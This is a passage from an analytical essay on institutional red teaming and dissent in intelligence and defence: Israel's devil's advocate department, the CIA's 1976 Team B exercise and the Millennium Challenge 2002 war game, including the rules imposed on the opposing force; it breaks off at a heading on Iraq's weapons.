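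Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, reports that a few attempts to create the post of adviser were short-lived. The three agencies made it known they would isolate anyone appointed, and successive prime ministers did not want an intermediary between themselves and the agencies. Roll, in *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?*, finds the same pattern repeatedly, in which an error leads to a review, the government adopts part of it, and institutional resistance stops the rest.

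It is uncertain how much real competition resulted. Kuperwasser, who headed Aman's research division from 2001 to 2006, wrote that Aman alone still had the duty and the ability to assemble a complete picture. In the first major test, Aman again missed a change in Egyptian strategy, this time because it was too suspicious. When Sadat flew to Jerusalem in November 1977 to offer peace, Aman still thought the visit might be part of a deception.

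### Ipcha Mistabra

Gazit set up a department of internal critics. Its official name was "control" or "review", but Israelis usually call it the devil's advocate or *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". In their history of the department, *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate", 2023), David Sternberg and two colleagues prefer "red team" to any of these names. They complain that "control" sounds mechanical, and that it shares a Hebrew root with "criticism" and so suggests carping with hindsight.

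The department reviews the research division's assessments and writes papers arguing against them. Kuperwasser describes its staff as very experienced officers with a reputation for unconventional thinking, whom the analysts respect. The department's memoranda go straight to Aman's director and all the major decision-makers, so the analysts under criticism cannot stop them. Since the mid-1980s its head has also reported directly to the director, a protection that Siman-Tov lacked.

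Besides criticising drafts, the devil's advocate unit writes papers on its own initiative about drastic changes for the worse that the defence establishment considers unlikely, to work out what would have to be true for them to happen. Had analysts done this in 1973, they might have asked how Egypt could gain from a war it expected to lose militarily, and the answer would have been something close to Sadat's plan.

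Sternberg and his colleagues distinguish four ways of doing devil's advocate work: opposing the assessment, shadowing the analysts, developing an alternative, and reviewing as a peer. According to *Intelligence Supervision*, Kobi Michael's 2024 review of their book for INSS, an Israeli security institute, critics using any of the four often struggle to find a claim to attack, because analysts write vaguely or mix several arguments together.

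The critics must also decide how hostile to be. The department was founded to shock and unsettle, but analysts who feel attacked stop inviting the critics to working discussions. The critics then miss what the analysts say and do, and their papers become easier to dismiss as ill-informed. Critics who talk with the analysts avoid this but risk absorbing their assumptions, so the book recommends a middle course.

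Alongside the devil's advocate department, Aman allows any analyst to write a "different opinion" memorandum disputing their own department's conclusions, and Kuperwasser says that senior officers do not hold this against them. The memoranda allow people who actually hold a minority view to express it, but analysts seldom write them. Kuperwasser suggests that the official assessment has usually taken their opinions into account already. That may be true, but a head of research cannot easily tell whether his subordinates are satisfied with the assessment or are keeping quiet out of caution.

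### The record before 2023

The department's clearest success was a warning that went unheeded. In July 2006, during the war with the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, a missile hit an Israeli naval vessel off Lebanon and killed four of the crew. The ship's anti-missile system was off because naval intelligence, which had been right against the consensus in 1973, denied that Hezbollah had such a weapon. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devils Advocacy and Cyber Security* recounts that the devil's advocate had argued that reports showed Hezbollah did have Iranian missiles of this type.

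This time someone had put the doubt in writing, yet the ship sailed as if nobody had. The department can send a paper to anyone, but it cannot require a commander to act on it or explain why he won't.

Veterans of the department discuss three other cases in the 2023 book: Israel's withdrawal from southern Lebanon in 2000, the discovery of a nuclear reactor in Syria, and the Arab uprisings of 2011. The uprisings surprised Aman even though it had a staff whose job included imagining radical change in the region.

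Four cases in five decades are too few to tell whether the department's judgement is good. People remember the contrary papers that came true and forget those that did not, and nobody has published a count of both. Sternberg and his colleagues argue that the department succeeds when competition forces analysts to sharpen their arguments and disclose their assumptions, whether or not its own forecast comes true. This standard is reasonable for a body whose duty is to argue the less likely side, but it is also convenient for former insiders to propose, since hardly any event could show that the department had failed. A fairer test would compare assessments before and after the department's criticism to see how often the analysts changed something that mattered.

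According to the paper, the department's effectiveness depended heavily on how much Aman's director trusted its head. The department's importance varied under successive directors, and one of them, Tamir Hayman, turned it into a civilian body. Attempts to copy it in the Mossad and the Shin Bet were weak, and a joint unit for all the services failed. Bar says that by October 2023 the department had fewer officers and a lower-ranking head than before, although it still issued warnings that year.

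### Is a permanent critic worth having?

American officials debated this almost as soon as the war ended. CIA Director William Colby wanted an "automatic challenge" to consensus built into analysis, and in 1974 his staff interviewed senior managers about creating one. Most opposed it, for reasons recorded in Marchio's history of the episode.

Several thought a standing devil's advocate would be artificial because everyone would know he was playing a part. They thought this would push him to ever more extreme positions and let his colleagues discount them. George Carver, who supervised the drafting of the joint estimates, added that majorities are sometimes wrong, but it is rash to assume they always are.

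If a unit objects to every assessment it receives, it is as likely to object to a correct one as to a mistaken one. By Bayes' rule, its objection alone therefore doesn't change the odds that the assessment is wrong. The evidence and reasoning in the unit's paper can still be valuable, but a busy minister who already knows what the conclusion will be may not read them. The unit's objections would be more informative if it sometimes reported that it had tried and failed to refute an assessment.

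Carver also feared that a contrary paper would confuse policymakers, and one of his officers asked what they were supposed to do with it besides worry. Richard Shryock, who had led the American inquiry into the 1973 failure, replied that the paper was mainly for the analysts, to remind them of what they might have overlooked or suppressed. He wanted a critic who did not share their preconceptions or read all the current intelligence. Mann and Luntz are good evidence for this. Israel's department is staffed by officers whom the analysts already respected, so they listen to it, but it is somewhat less independent.

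A unit that keeps describing disasters will also be wrong most of the time, and people will stop listening. The spring alert of 1973 had this effect. The usual reply is that even an improbable disaster may deserve preparation. If an unnecessary mobilisation costs C, and mobilising would prevent a loss L from a surprise attack, mobilising is worthwhile whenever the probability of attack is greater than C/L. If L were fifty times C, the threshold would be 2%, and an estimate of "low probability" would not be a reason against mobilising. But a country can't mobilise every month, so the critics have to be selective. The proposal that reached Colby in 1975 reserved the devil's advocate mainly for estimates that were unusually important or controversial, or would do great harm if wrong.

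Low prestige is the hardest of these problems to solve through organizational design, because a director can give the critics rank, good officers and access, but his successor can take them away. According to the American study, managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have any effect. Marchio found no record that Colby decided on the proposal.

### The "tenth man rule"

In the popular account, Israel adopted a rule after 1973 that if nine people examine the same information and agree, the tenth must disagree, however unlikely his position seems. Max Brooks's zombie novel *World War Z* (2006) and its film adaptation made the idea famous. *How Israeli Intelligence Failures Led to a "Devil's Advocate" Role* (Kaplan, 2017) presents the "tenth man" as Israel's actual response to the war.

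The department is real, but insiders' descriptions of its work do not match the tenth man rule. Kuperwasser lists Aman's safeguards against groupthink as a culture of open disagreement, the devil's advocate office and the "different opinion" memoranda. None of these requires the last person in the room to object when everyone else agrees. Analysts write the memoranda because they disagree. The office has a permanent staff that picks its subjects and does its own research, whereas a tenth man has only the length of a meeting to prepare his case.

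In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, on Colby's staff in Washington, made a proposal closer to the rule. He suggested adding an "artificial" dissent, labelled as such, to National Intelligence Estimates that had passed unanimously year after year.

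## Team A and Team B, 1976

In 1976, as an experiment in competitive analysis, the CIA let a panel of outsiders called Team B examine its secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces. The panel's members were chosen for their opinions. One was General Graham, by then retired, who had earlier suggested adding artificial dissents to unanimous estimates and now helped to write a dissent he believed. The panel concluded that the government's analysts had misunderstood what the Soviet Union wanted and had underestimated the threat for years.

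### How the second team came about

Each year, in time for the new defence budget, the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint formal judgement, on Soviet strategic nuclear forces. By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, whose businessmen, retired officers and other public figures reviewed the agencies' work, thought these estimates too mild. Pipes (1986), who led the Team B panel, gives some of the reasons in *Team B*, his defence of the exercise. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had published evidence that the agencies persistently underestimated the Soviet nuclear threat, and the CIA had raised its estimate of Soviet military spending from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%.

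In August 1975 the board asked President Ford for a competitive analysis. Colby had favoured critics inside the CIA but did not want outsiders second-guessing his staff, and he offered a review of the agency's past estimates instead. According to the board's executive secretary, that review was so damning that Colby's successor, George Bush, had to accept the board's proposal. Bush agreed in June 1976.

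Three outside teams each examined one subject: Soviet air defences, the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and Soviet strategic objectives. Team A was the officials from several agencies who were already drafting the 1976 estimate. "Team B" usually means the team on objectives, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia and a critic of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow.

Pipes chose two generals from a list of candidates the CIA gave him and proposed nine more people, of whom the CIA accepted seven. Besides Graham, they included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence, and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young official at the arms-control agency. The team's own report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), describes the members as "deliberately selected" from experts known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the official consensus.

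Accounts differ on who selected Team B. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) that members of the advisory board had taken an active part. Pipes replied that he had never met any of the board's members before he joined, and that he had picked the team himself with the CIA's approval. He may well be right about who chose the team, but the team did know what the board wanted. The CIA memorandum *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that Pipes opened the meeting by distributing a board member's letter to Bush explaining the experiment's purpose.

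Team B's instructions, like its membership, favored the view that the Soviet threat was greater than estimated. The team had to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimates stated. If so, it had to explain what had gone wrong. When Pipes asked whether he was to be a judge or an advocate, officials told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the estimate, and nobody appointed a team to argue that the threat was smaller.

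### The meeting at Langley

The CIA gave Team B the intelligence that Team A was using, along with any extra material it requested. The members had to read the most sensitive papers at the agency's headquarters in Langley, Virginia. They had at most twelve weeks and complained that this was too short.

The two sides worked apart, exchanged drafts in late October and met on 5 November before a crowded room. Howard Stoertz, the officer responsible for the estimate, let his junior staff begin. Pipes recalls that the first of them had barely started criticising Team B's draft when a Team B member asked him a question, and he sat with his mouth open, unable to answer. The Senate committee later faulted the agencies for sending relatively junior specialists to debate such prestigious opponents. A debate this uneven was a poor way to judge Soviet intentions, because its outcome could reflect the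 debaters' experience and confidence.

Pipes says that Team B's members disagreed so sharply over the final part of their report, the general assessment of Soviet aims, that for a while it seemed to need separate majority and minority statements. They edited it repeatedly until they agreed, so readers of the finished report could not see where these critics of the official consensus had disagreed among themselves.

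### The charge of mirror-imaging

Team B's main charge was that the analysts had attributed American reasoning to Soviet leaders, an error called mirror-imaging. Satellites and listening devices gave the analysts excellent information about weapons, but very little about what the weapons were for. Yet nobody can assess a weapon without some idea of its owner's purpose. Pipes's example is a man buying a knife, which means something different if he leads a street gang than if he is a chef. According to Team B, the analysts avoided the question of purpose and so, without noticing, assumed that Soviet leaders wanted what Americans would want in their place.

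Many American strategists believed in mutual assured destruction, the idea that if each side can devastate the other even after a surprise attack, neither can win, and nuclear weapons are useful only for deterrence. An analyst who expects Soviet leaders to think this way will also expect them to stop building weapons once they can deter an attack, and to spend the money on consumers instead. He will dismiss their generals' writings about victory as rhetoric. American and Israeli analysts had misjudged Sadat in much the same way in 1973.

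Team B took the generals' writings seriously. It concluded that Soviet leaders thought a nuclear war could be fought and won, that they were seeking superiority in every branch of the armed forces, and that their caution came from weakness and would fade as they grew stronger. It believed their ultimate aim was worldwide dominance and warned that the danger might reach a first peak between 1980 and 1983. The team cited a large civil defence programme and more than 700 military facilities hardened against nuclear attack as physical evidence. It also noted that the Soviet Union could turn its new SS-20 medium-range missile into an intercontinental one by adding a third stage.

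Team B was right to criticize the analysts' method, but two of its technical papers show that its own premise shaped its reading of the evidence just as strongly.

One concerned the Backfire, a new bomber whose range the CIA and military intelligence had long disputed. According to The Space Review, the range mattered because a bomber that could reach the United States might count as a strategic weapon under an arms-control treaty. Team B fairly listed the evidence that the Backfire was meant for targets in Europe and China. The Soviet air force had few tanker aircraft, its crews had hardly practised refuelling, and the bomber's missions so far had been short. The team then suggested that the Backfire's real purpose might not become apparent until more were in service. That could have been true, but it meant the existing evidence could hardly count against the team's view.

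The other paper dealt with American missile submarines. The estimators had judged that the Soviet Union had little chance of learning to find and track them in the open ocean within ten years. Team B reasonably called this too confident, since the same estimators admitted knowing little about the direction of Soviet research. But it went further, suggesting that the Soviets might already "have, in fact, deployed some operational non-acoustic systems." The Soviet Union had spent heavily on detection methods that did not rely on sound, and the team found it hard to understand why no system had appeared.

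Heavy spending is a reason to think a system might exist, but failing to see one is not. American intelligence could have either spotted or missed a real system, but would have had nothing to spot if there were none. By Bayes' rule, seeing nothing therefore either lowers the odds that the system exists or leaves them unchanged.

### How the forecasts turned out

The official estimates had underestimated Soviet forces in the 1960s, although Team B went on to overestimate later ones. In 1964 the estimators saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted to match the American number of intercontinental missiles. According to Pipes, it had done so by 1969. The estimators also expected the Soviet fleet of medium bombers and tankers to shrink from almost 900 to between 290 and 510 by 1970, but it still had 650 aircraft in 1976.

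Their worst error was about Soviet military spending. A source who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970 reported a total twice as high as the American estimate. Team B took this as proof that the armed forces had priority in the economy, and it was certainly evidence that they were a heavy burden. But satellites had already counted the forces, so the higher total meant that each missile cost more than analysts had thought, not that there were more missiles.

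Team B compiled most of this record with hindsight, to show a pattern of underestimation, but its report also includes some overestimates. Estimators in the 1960s expected new medium-range missiles to arrive sooner than they did, and in 1969 they forecast "substantial numbers" of one that the Soviet Union never deployed on that scale.

Team B's forecast for the Backfire bomber is the easiest of its forecasts to check. In 1976 just over 20 were in service, and the team thought the factory would have built perhaps 500 by early 1984, which would have required about 65 a year. The CIA wrote *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* in response to concern that output might have exceeded 30 a year. At 30 a year, the total would have reached about 240 by early 1984, less than half the forecast.

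No Soviet system that could track the submarines across the open ocean has come to light. The estimators' ten-year forecast was overconfident, but it seems to have been right.

Missile accuracy was the subject of another outside team, though Pipes's team also complained that the estimators had underrated Soviet progress. Accuracy is usually expressed as the radius within which half the warheads land, known as the circular error probable, or CEP. If a warhead destroys a missile silo whenever it lands within a distance r, its chance of doing so is

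1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 300 metres of it. If the missile's CEP (the radius around the target within which half of its warheads land) is 200 metres, a warhead has a 79% chance of destroying the silo, but with a CEP of 400 metres the chance is only 32%. A twofold error in estimating CEP can therefore change whether a surprise attack on American silos looks feasible. Soviet tests of the missiles modernised in the late 1970s showed a CEP of about 400 metres, and Soviet planners assumed 350 to 400. American analysts had estimated that these missiles were significantly more accurate.

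Raymond Garthoff, a Cold War historian who had once worked on such estimates, went further, writing that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*). That is too sweeping if it includes the warning about mirror-imaging, which Team B's bad forecasts do not refute. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends the report, arguing that some of the analytical faults it identified persist in American assessments of adversaries.

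### Whether Team B changed the estimate

Both sides presented their conclusions to the advisory board on 2 December. Pipes listened with "mounting disbelief" as Team A put forward an estimate that, he says, agreed with his own on every essential point. He suspected that Bush had ordered the revision. Bush signed the final estimate on 21 December, and five days later the *New York Times* reported on its front page that the CIA now believed the Soviet Union was seeking superiority.

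The Senate committee rejected a press claim that Team B had turned the estimate around "180 degrees". Stoertz, replying to Pipes's article, wrote that the agencies had been growing more worried for several years because Soviet programmes continued at full pace after the 1972 arms agreements. Team B's own report supports his account, since it quotes the 1975 estimate, in which the agencies were already asking whether Soviet leaders wanted "some form of strategic nuclear superiority". Stoertz did accept that some of the changes in 1976 answered valid points from the three outside teams, and he gave the teams some of the credit for the greater attention later estimators paid to Soviet doctrine.

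Pipes claims that Team B had a larger influence outside the agencies. Nitze helped to found the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher defence spending. Nearly thirty of its members received senior posts at the start of Ronald Reagan's presidency. The leaks about Team B had helped the committee by publicising the subject, but they also made it harder to treat the exercise as a neutral test of intelligence methods.

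### The Senate review and its critics

The Senate committee published its review in February 1978. It approved of asking outside experts to criticise estimates, and it thought the two technical teams had done useful work because they and the analysts had learned from each other. It was more critical of Pipes's team, which it said represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", so the outcome was predetermined. It also said the team had spent much of its effort attacking old estimates instead of writing alternatives to the new one. The committee recommended more competitive analysis, but by panels with a broad range of views.

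Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the agencies already had the right to dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than the CIA did. Senator Malcolm Wallop replied that until recently the agencies had confined such dissents to "little footnotes". He also objected that the committee had refused to say which side was right about the Soviet Union. He argued that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it is true.

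Wallop had a point. The committee praised the technical teams for cooperating with the analysts, but American estimates later overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Cooperation evidently did not guarantee a correct estimate, though it is uncertain how much the outside team contributed to the error.

Pipes thought the review was biased. Its drafter, Harold Ford, had recently retired from the CIA and later went back, so Pipes complained that Team A had in effect investigated Team B. The committee did let Pipes, Nitze and Graham read the classified draft, and it made changes after they protested. Critics made the same complaint of bias about Pipes's own team. Someone has to choose the reviewers as well as the teams, and whichever side the reviewers criticise will be suspicious of their backgrounds.

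### A contest or a chosen conclusion

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan gave the best defence of Team B's membership. He saw no reason for a rival team to be representative, since its job was to find out why the estimates had been misleading. If someone had run the experiment in 1962, after American fears of a Soviet missile lead had proved false, the right members would have been people who had doubted the lead.

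This makes sense when analysts are still making the old mistake, but by 1976 they had spent several years correcting it. A team picked to push further in the same direction risked correcting the same error twice, which is consistent with what happened to the Backfire forecast.

Selection by opinion also makes a team's conclusion less informative. Suppose a panel of known pessimists would report a graver threat with probability 0.95 if the threat was graver, and 0.9 if it was not. A report of a graver threat should then multiply the odds of one by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06. If the probabilities for a more open-minded panel were 0.8 and 0.2, the same report would multiply the odds by four. Team B's headline finding, like the objection of a devil's advocate who always objects, gave almost no information as a second opinion, whatever the merits of its arguments.

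A contest between partisans can be fair, as in court, if each side has an advocate and the judge did not bring the case. The 1976 exercise met neither condition. Only Team B was told to argue as strongly as it could, while Team A was supposed to give its best judgement, so a compromise halfway between them would favour Team B. The board that heard both teams had asked for the experiment because it already believed that the estimates were too low.

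The choice of members would have been easier to defend if Pipes had looked for people with different knowledge, like the Israeli officers Mann and Luntz, instead of people whose conclusion was already known. Team B did bring some knowledge, because it had read Soviet military writings closely. A fairer panel would have included people who knew those writings equally well and interpreted them differently. It would also have been free to report that the estimate was sound, and both sides would have given forecasts with dates so that they could be checked later. A reader in 1984 could count the Backfires but had no comparable way to test the claim that Soviet leaders sought world dominance.

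Presenting rival interpretations in the estimate itself would have been simpler. In one estimate that the State Department has published, the drafters first gave the view that Soviet leaders thought decisive superiority was attainable, then the view that those leaders saw the question as much more open. A president reading this would at least learn that his analysts disagreed, and why.

Even a well-matched pair of teams may share a blind spot. The Senate committee found that Team A and Team B were both preoccupied with military hardware and paid too little attention to world events largely unrelated to the arms race.

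## Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, the US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the American armed services to fight together, ran the services' largest and most expensive war game to that point. A red team under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, sank 19 American ships in its opening attack. The command put most of the ships back and tightened the restrictions on the red team until the American side won. Team B had only written an assessment, but Van Riper was fighting a simulated war, so someone had to decide what each attack had achieved. The command made those decisions, even though the game was testing its own ideas.

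### What the exercise was for

Congress had ordered the exercise to explore how American forces would fight after 2010. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, drew on interviews with the main commanders and on the command's own report. He puts the cost at $250 million and counts 13,500 participants across 17 simulation sites and nine live training grounds. About a fifth of the forces exercised live. The rest fought in a simulation the command had assembled from 42 models, most of which the services had built separately for their own use.

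The scenario was set in 2007. Blue, the American side, had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. Red had 90 and played the forces of a rogue commander in a Gulf state resembling Iran or Iraq. A control group under another retired general, Gary Luck, ran the simulation, decided the outcomes and could intervene.

The command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", the theory that better information would let American forces win in weeks a war that would otherwise take months. The theory had four main supporting concepts:

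- Operational net assessment was a database and a way of analysing the adversary as a system of connected parts, so that staff could predict how he would respond.
- Effects-based operations would use those predictions to choose among military, diplomatic, economic and other measures.
- A standing headquarters of 55 specialists would join a commander as soon as a crisis began.
- A coordination group would connect him with civilian agencies.

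General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, chose Van Riper because he was controversial and, in Kernan's words, "devious". Van Riper already distrusted the concepts. In the previous year's game, controllers had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The command then reported to Congress that the game had supported the concepts. When Van Riper objected, the command promised him free play the next time. Shortly before the 2002 exercise, Kernan said publicly that the opposing force "has the ability to win here".

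### The first attack

In a secret report dated 12 August, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper explained why he struck first. Blue had given him an ultimatum that expired on 27 July and had rejected two attempts to open talks. On 26 July he rehearsed the attack over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, and Blue did not react. The next morning a second group of amphibious ships came through the straits. The real American government had recently announced a policy of pre-emption, so he assumed that Blue would attack no matter what he did.

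Red sent its most sensitive messages by courier and practised using flashing lights from control towers instead of radio, which gave Blue little to intercept. Red fired missiles from shore launchers, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats loaded with explosives made suicide attacks. The attack overwhelmed Aegis, the radar system that tracks and tries to intercept incoming missiles. Blue lost 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier and five amphibious ships. Van Riper told Zenko that it was over in five or ten minutes.

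The operational net assessment tool should have warned Blue of the attack. An intelligence summary of 15 July had noted that Red seemed to be training to hit a valuable American ship with air-launched and surface-launched missiles almost simultaneously. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's experiments, could see both sides' moves and was watching for whether Bell's staff would notice the danger. He said they had "absolutely no idea" that an attack was coming, and told reporters in September that the tool had obviously failed (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). Bell himself had sensed the danger, apparently from talking with other commanders.

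### The restart and the score

Luck called Kernan to say that Van Riper had "slimed all of the ships". Real troops were waiting at Fort Bragg, off San Diego and in the Californian desert for a landing that the exercise had to include. Kernan directed the controllers to refloat the fleet, and later told Zenko he didn't have much choice.

The controllers also lowered the count of ships Red had destroyed. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had judged the damage from the simulated hits. When it emerged that a fault in the simulation had stopped Blue's defences from shooting down air-launched missiles, he removed every hit by such a missile, which saved one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. The controllers nevertheless ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper's report quotes their basis for this figure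 as the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise".

### The constraints on Red

Red was under some restrictions from the start, and many more were added after the attack. The table lists the main ones from Van Riper's report, along with a ban, described by Zenko, on firing at transport aircraft.

| Date | Constraint | Imposed by | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
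| Before the start | No attacks on American forces travelling to the Gulf | Control group | Blue could not revise its opening plan in time |
| From the start | No major night attacks except in response to Blue | Control group | Too few staff to run the game around the clock |
| 27 July | No terrorist attack on an aircraft bringing in forces | Control group | The computer that tracked deployments was short of memory |
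| 29 July | At night Blue may start combat on land, but Red may not | Control group | None recorded |
| 29 July | Van Riper's chief of staff takes orders directly from the exercise director | Exercise director | Blue had not "set conditions" for its landing |
| 29 July | Red leaves air-defence radars on for Blue to find and destroy | Control group | The landing had to go ahead |
| Before the landing | No fire at V-22 or C-130 transport aircraft | Control group | None recorded |
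| 29 July | No chemical weapons | Exercise director | Out of character for Red's commander |
| 3 August | Blue's senior adviser decides where Red's chemical weapons are | Not named | None recorded |
| 5 August | Red surrenders two of four disputed islands | Control group | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four |

The order of 29 July to the chief of staff effectively removed Van Riper from command. He complained to Kernan, who told him he was playing out of character. Van Riper then told his team to follow the chief of staff's orders and stayed on as an adviser. From that point, his report says, the exercise director and Blue's senior adviser set the main battlefield conditions for both sides. Blue's sensors could not find Red's commander in the simulation, so from 5 August a script supplied his location each day until Blue killed him, as planned, on 9 August.

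### Van Riper's case

Van Riper concluded that the result had been preordained since at least 31 July. He believed Blue no longer faced an enemy who could think, adapt and win, and that the command could honestly present the exercise only as training.

He also thought that Blue had done badly by its own standards despite this help. It took 23 days to bring in enough forces and begin its offensive, and Red still held the southern mainland when the fighting ended. Effects-based operations were supposed to combine force with diplomacy and persuasion, but Red saw almost nothing except bombing. Controllers told him afterwards that Blue had prepared many information operations, but that for some reason these never reached his team. For missile defence, Blue's ships fired 117 interceptors in a game set in 2007, although the Navy did not expect to have the first 50 suitable ones until 2008.

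When Blue bombed Red's communications, the controllers wrongly assumed that Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept, and they based some of their rulings on this. They dropped this assumption only after detailed briefings on how Van Riper actually commanded his forces. Team B had accused the CIA's analysts of the same error, mirror-imaging. In this exercise the controllers made it, so it affected the score.

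He worried most that American troops would go to war using methods that had "never been properly grounded in any sort of an experiment", as he told the *Army Times* in a remark reprinted by Slate.

### The command's case

Kernan began his defence by saying that he had the C-17 transports for only 36 hours, because the services needed their aircraft for operations in Afghanistan and at home. If Red had contaminated the landing area with chemicals, a real commander would have waited or gone elsewhere. Kernan could do neither, because the aircraft would leave and the troops could land only at certain training grounds.

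He also blamed the simulation for some of the losses. The real ships in the exercise had to stay in narrow lanes near the coast, and the simulation copied their positions. This put Blue's fleet within sight of the enemy shore, although the Navy would normally have kept it over the horizon. The controllers had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defence systems because they kept firing at civilian aircraft and merchant ships.

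The retired officer's correction does not resolve these objections, because he removed only the hits by air-launched missiles. Nobody can say how many ships a properly placed and defended fleet would have lost. But neither fault explains why Bell's staff did not anticipate the attack, and Cash did not claim that either one did.

Cash added that Van Riper had confused a red team with an opposing force. A red team, as Cash used the term, attacks a concept from the day someone first writes it down, whereas an opposing force creates the conditions in which other people train or experiment. At the Army's National Training Center, which Cash had run, the opposing commander could think freely but not act freely. The distinction is reasonable, and much military training depends on it, but a commander whose job is to create those conditions doesn't have "the ability to win". Kernan told reporters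 that he wished he had never used the words "free play".

### Whether the restart and the constraints were justified

The restart was reasonable, because thousands of people had come for the later stages and stopping on the fourth day would have wasted most of what Congress had paid for. Van Riper wanted to press his advantage, according to Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. But he had played in many such games, and OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail* reports that he expected the controllers to reset this one and had his team prepare for another round.

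Changing the score is much harder to defend, because the exercise could have continued without it. The controllers could have recorded the loss, moved the ships to realistic positions and begun a second run. Gary Anderson served on the red team. In *Six Rules for Wargaming* (War on the Rocks, 2015), he and Dilegge write that the controllers restored the fleet several times and took away more of Red's capabilities each time. They say the controllers had assured Red that the analysis would note the earlier runs, but it did not.

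Whether a constraint was justified depends on what the command was trying to learn. Kernan admitted forcing Blue into one risky raid, but said he wanted to see how quickly Bell's headquarters could turn new intelligence into orders. Whether the raid succeeded mattered less. A scripted enemy is good enough for that purpose, but beating one doesn't show that the concepts would work against an enemy who resists, because the controllers would have arranged the victory anyway.

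By this test, protecting the transport aircraft was defensible because it let the live landing happen, but making Red surrender two islands was not. Blue could not gather enough force for an offensive meant to be rapid and decisive, and the exercise should have revealed that kind of problem.

The ban on chemical weapons is harder to judge. Kernan's point about the 36 hours is a good reason to forbid them at the landing site while the aircraft were available. But on 29 July the exercise director gave a different reason, that Red's commander would not use them, and Cash repeated it in September. Van Riper replied that the character he had been given, supplied by Cash's own directorate, was clearly willing to use them if Blue invaded the mainland. His chief of staff asked again on 1 August and was told that Blue's response would be too highly classified for the exercise.

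### Whether the published conclusions were honest

Kernan was more candid in September than the charge of rigging suggests. He agreed that Red had sunk the fleet and acknowledged the ban on chemical weapons. He sent only two of the four main concepts forward for approval, the standing headquarters and the civilian coordination group. Both concern how a staff is organised, which a scripted game can test fairly well. He thought effects-based operations would become American doctrine, "but it ain't ready yet", and said the tools for operational net assessment did not exist.

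Other statements were less careful. Kernan insisted in the same briefing that the command "did not preconceive anything". General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, denied that anyone had rigged the exercise. Zenko says senior officials told the press that the exercise had validated every major concept. Slate quotes a retired colonel who liked the concepts but objected to any suggestion "that we've validated them".

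Air Force general William Hobbins told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for its article *Expeditionary Test*, that stealth aircraft had been able to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences. His printed remarks did not mention that controllers had ordered Red to expose its radars and planned to switch off any that survived. Stealth may have contributed to that success, but the magazine's readers had no way to judge how much.

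U.S. Joint Forces Command's 752-page *Millenium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, which the public could not read for about a decade, confirms that the exercise was scripted. Zenko quotes its admission that controllers constrained Red until "the end state was scripted", which "ensured a blue team operational victory". Yet the report's opening summary calls the exercise the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". Elsewhere, according to Jones, the report describes the loss of the carrier group as "moderately unsuccessful". Around the time of the exercise, the command's officials publicly denied the scripting that their own report later recorded.

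Van Riper gave six copies of his own report to the command's leaders and heard nothing back. Kernan told reporters that Van Riper himself had classified it as secret. In 2013, Jones asked for its release, and the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) records that five agencies took eleven years to review it. Van Riper told Jones that officials could have released the redacted version the day after he wrote the report.

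### Who controls the rules

Kernan appointed a capable opponent who disagreed with him, which sponsors of red teams often avoid doing. Van Riper thought independently throughout, but the command controlled the rules, the scoring of his attacks and the official account of what they had shown, so it could neutralise him without changing his mind. The Israeli devil's advocate department can at least send its papers directly to decision-makers, bypassing the analysts. Van Riper had no such channel, and the public heard his objections in 2002 because someone leaked his e-mail to the *Army Times*.

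Umpires had failed in this way before. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002), when Japan rehearsed the Battle of Midway in 1942, several of its carriers were sunk in the game. The umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending the officers who had planned the battle, and Japan then lost carriers in the real battle.

Anderson and Dilegge conclude that the people whose concept is being tested should never run the test. Letting the red team set the rules would only have reversed the bias, since Van Riper had set out to win and so to discredit the concepts. A retired Army officer who had played in several war games with him complained to the *Army Times* that he was "real obnoxious" about playing Red as freely as possible. An umpire who answered to neither side could have recorded each run before anyone reset the game, and published the restrictions alongside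 the results.

Bell said that Van Riper had "sunk my damn navy", and thought Van Riper had done exactly what a red team should. Bell estimates that he set up at least 20 red teams in his later commands in Europe and Korea.

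## The estimate of Iraq's weapons, October 2002

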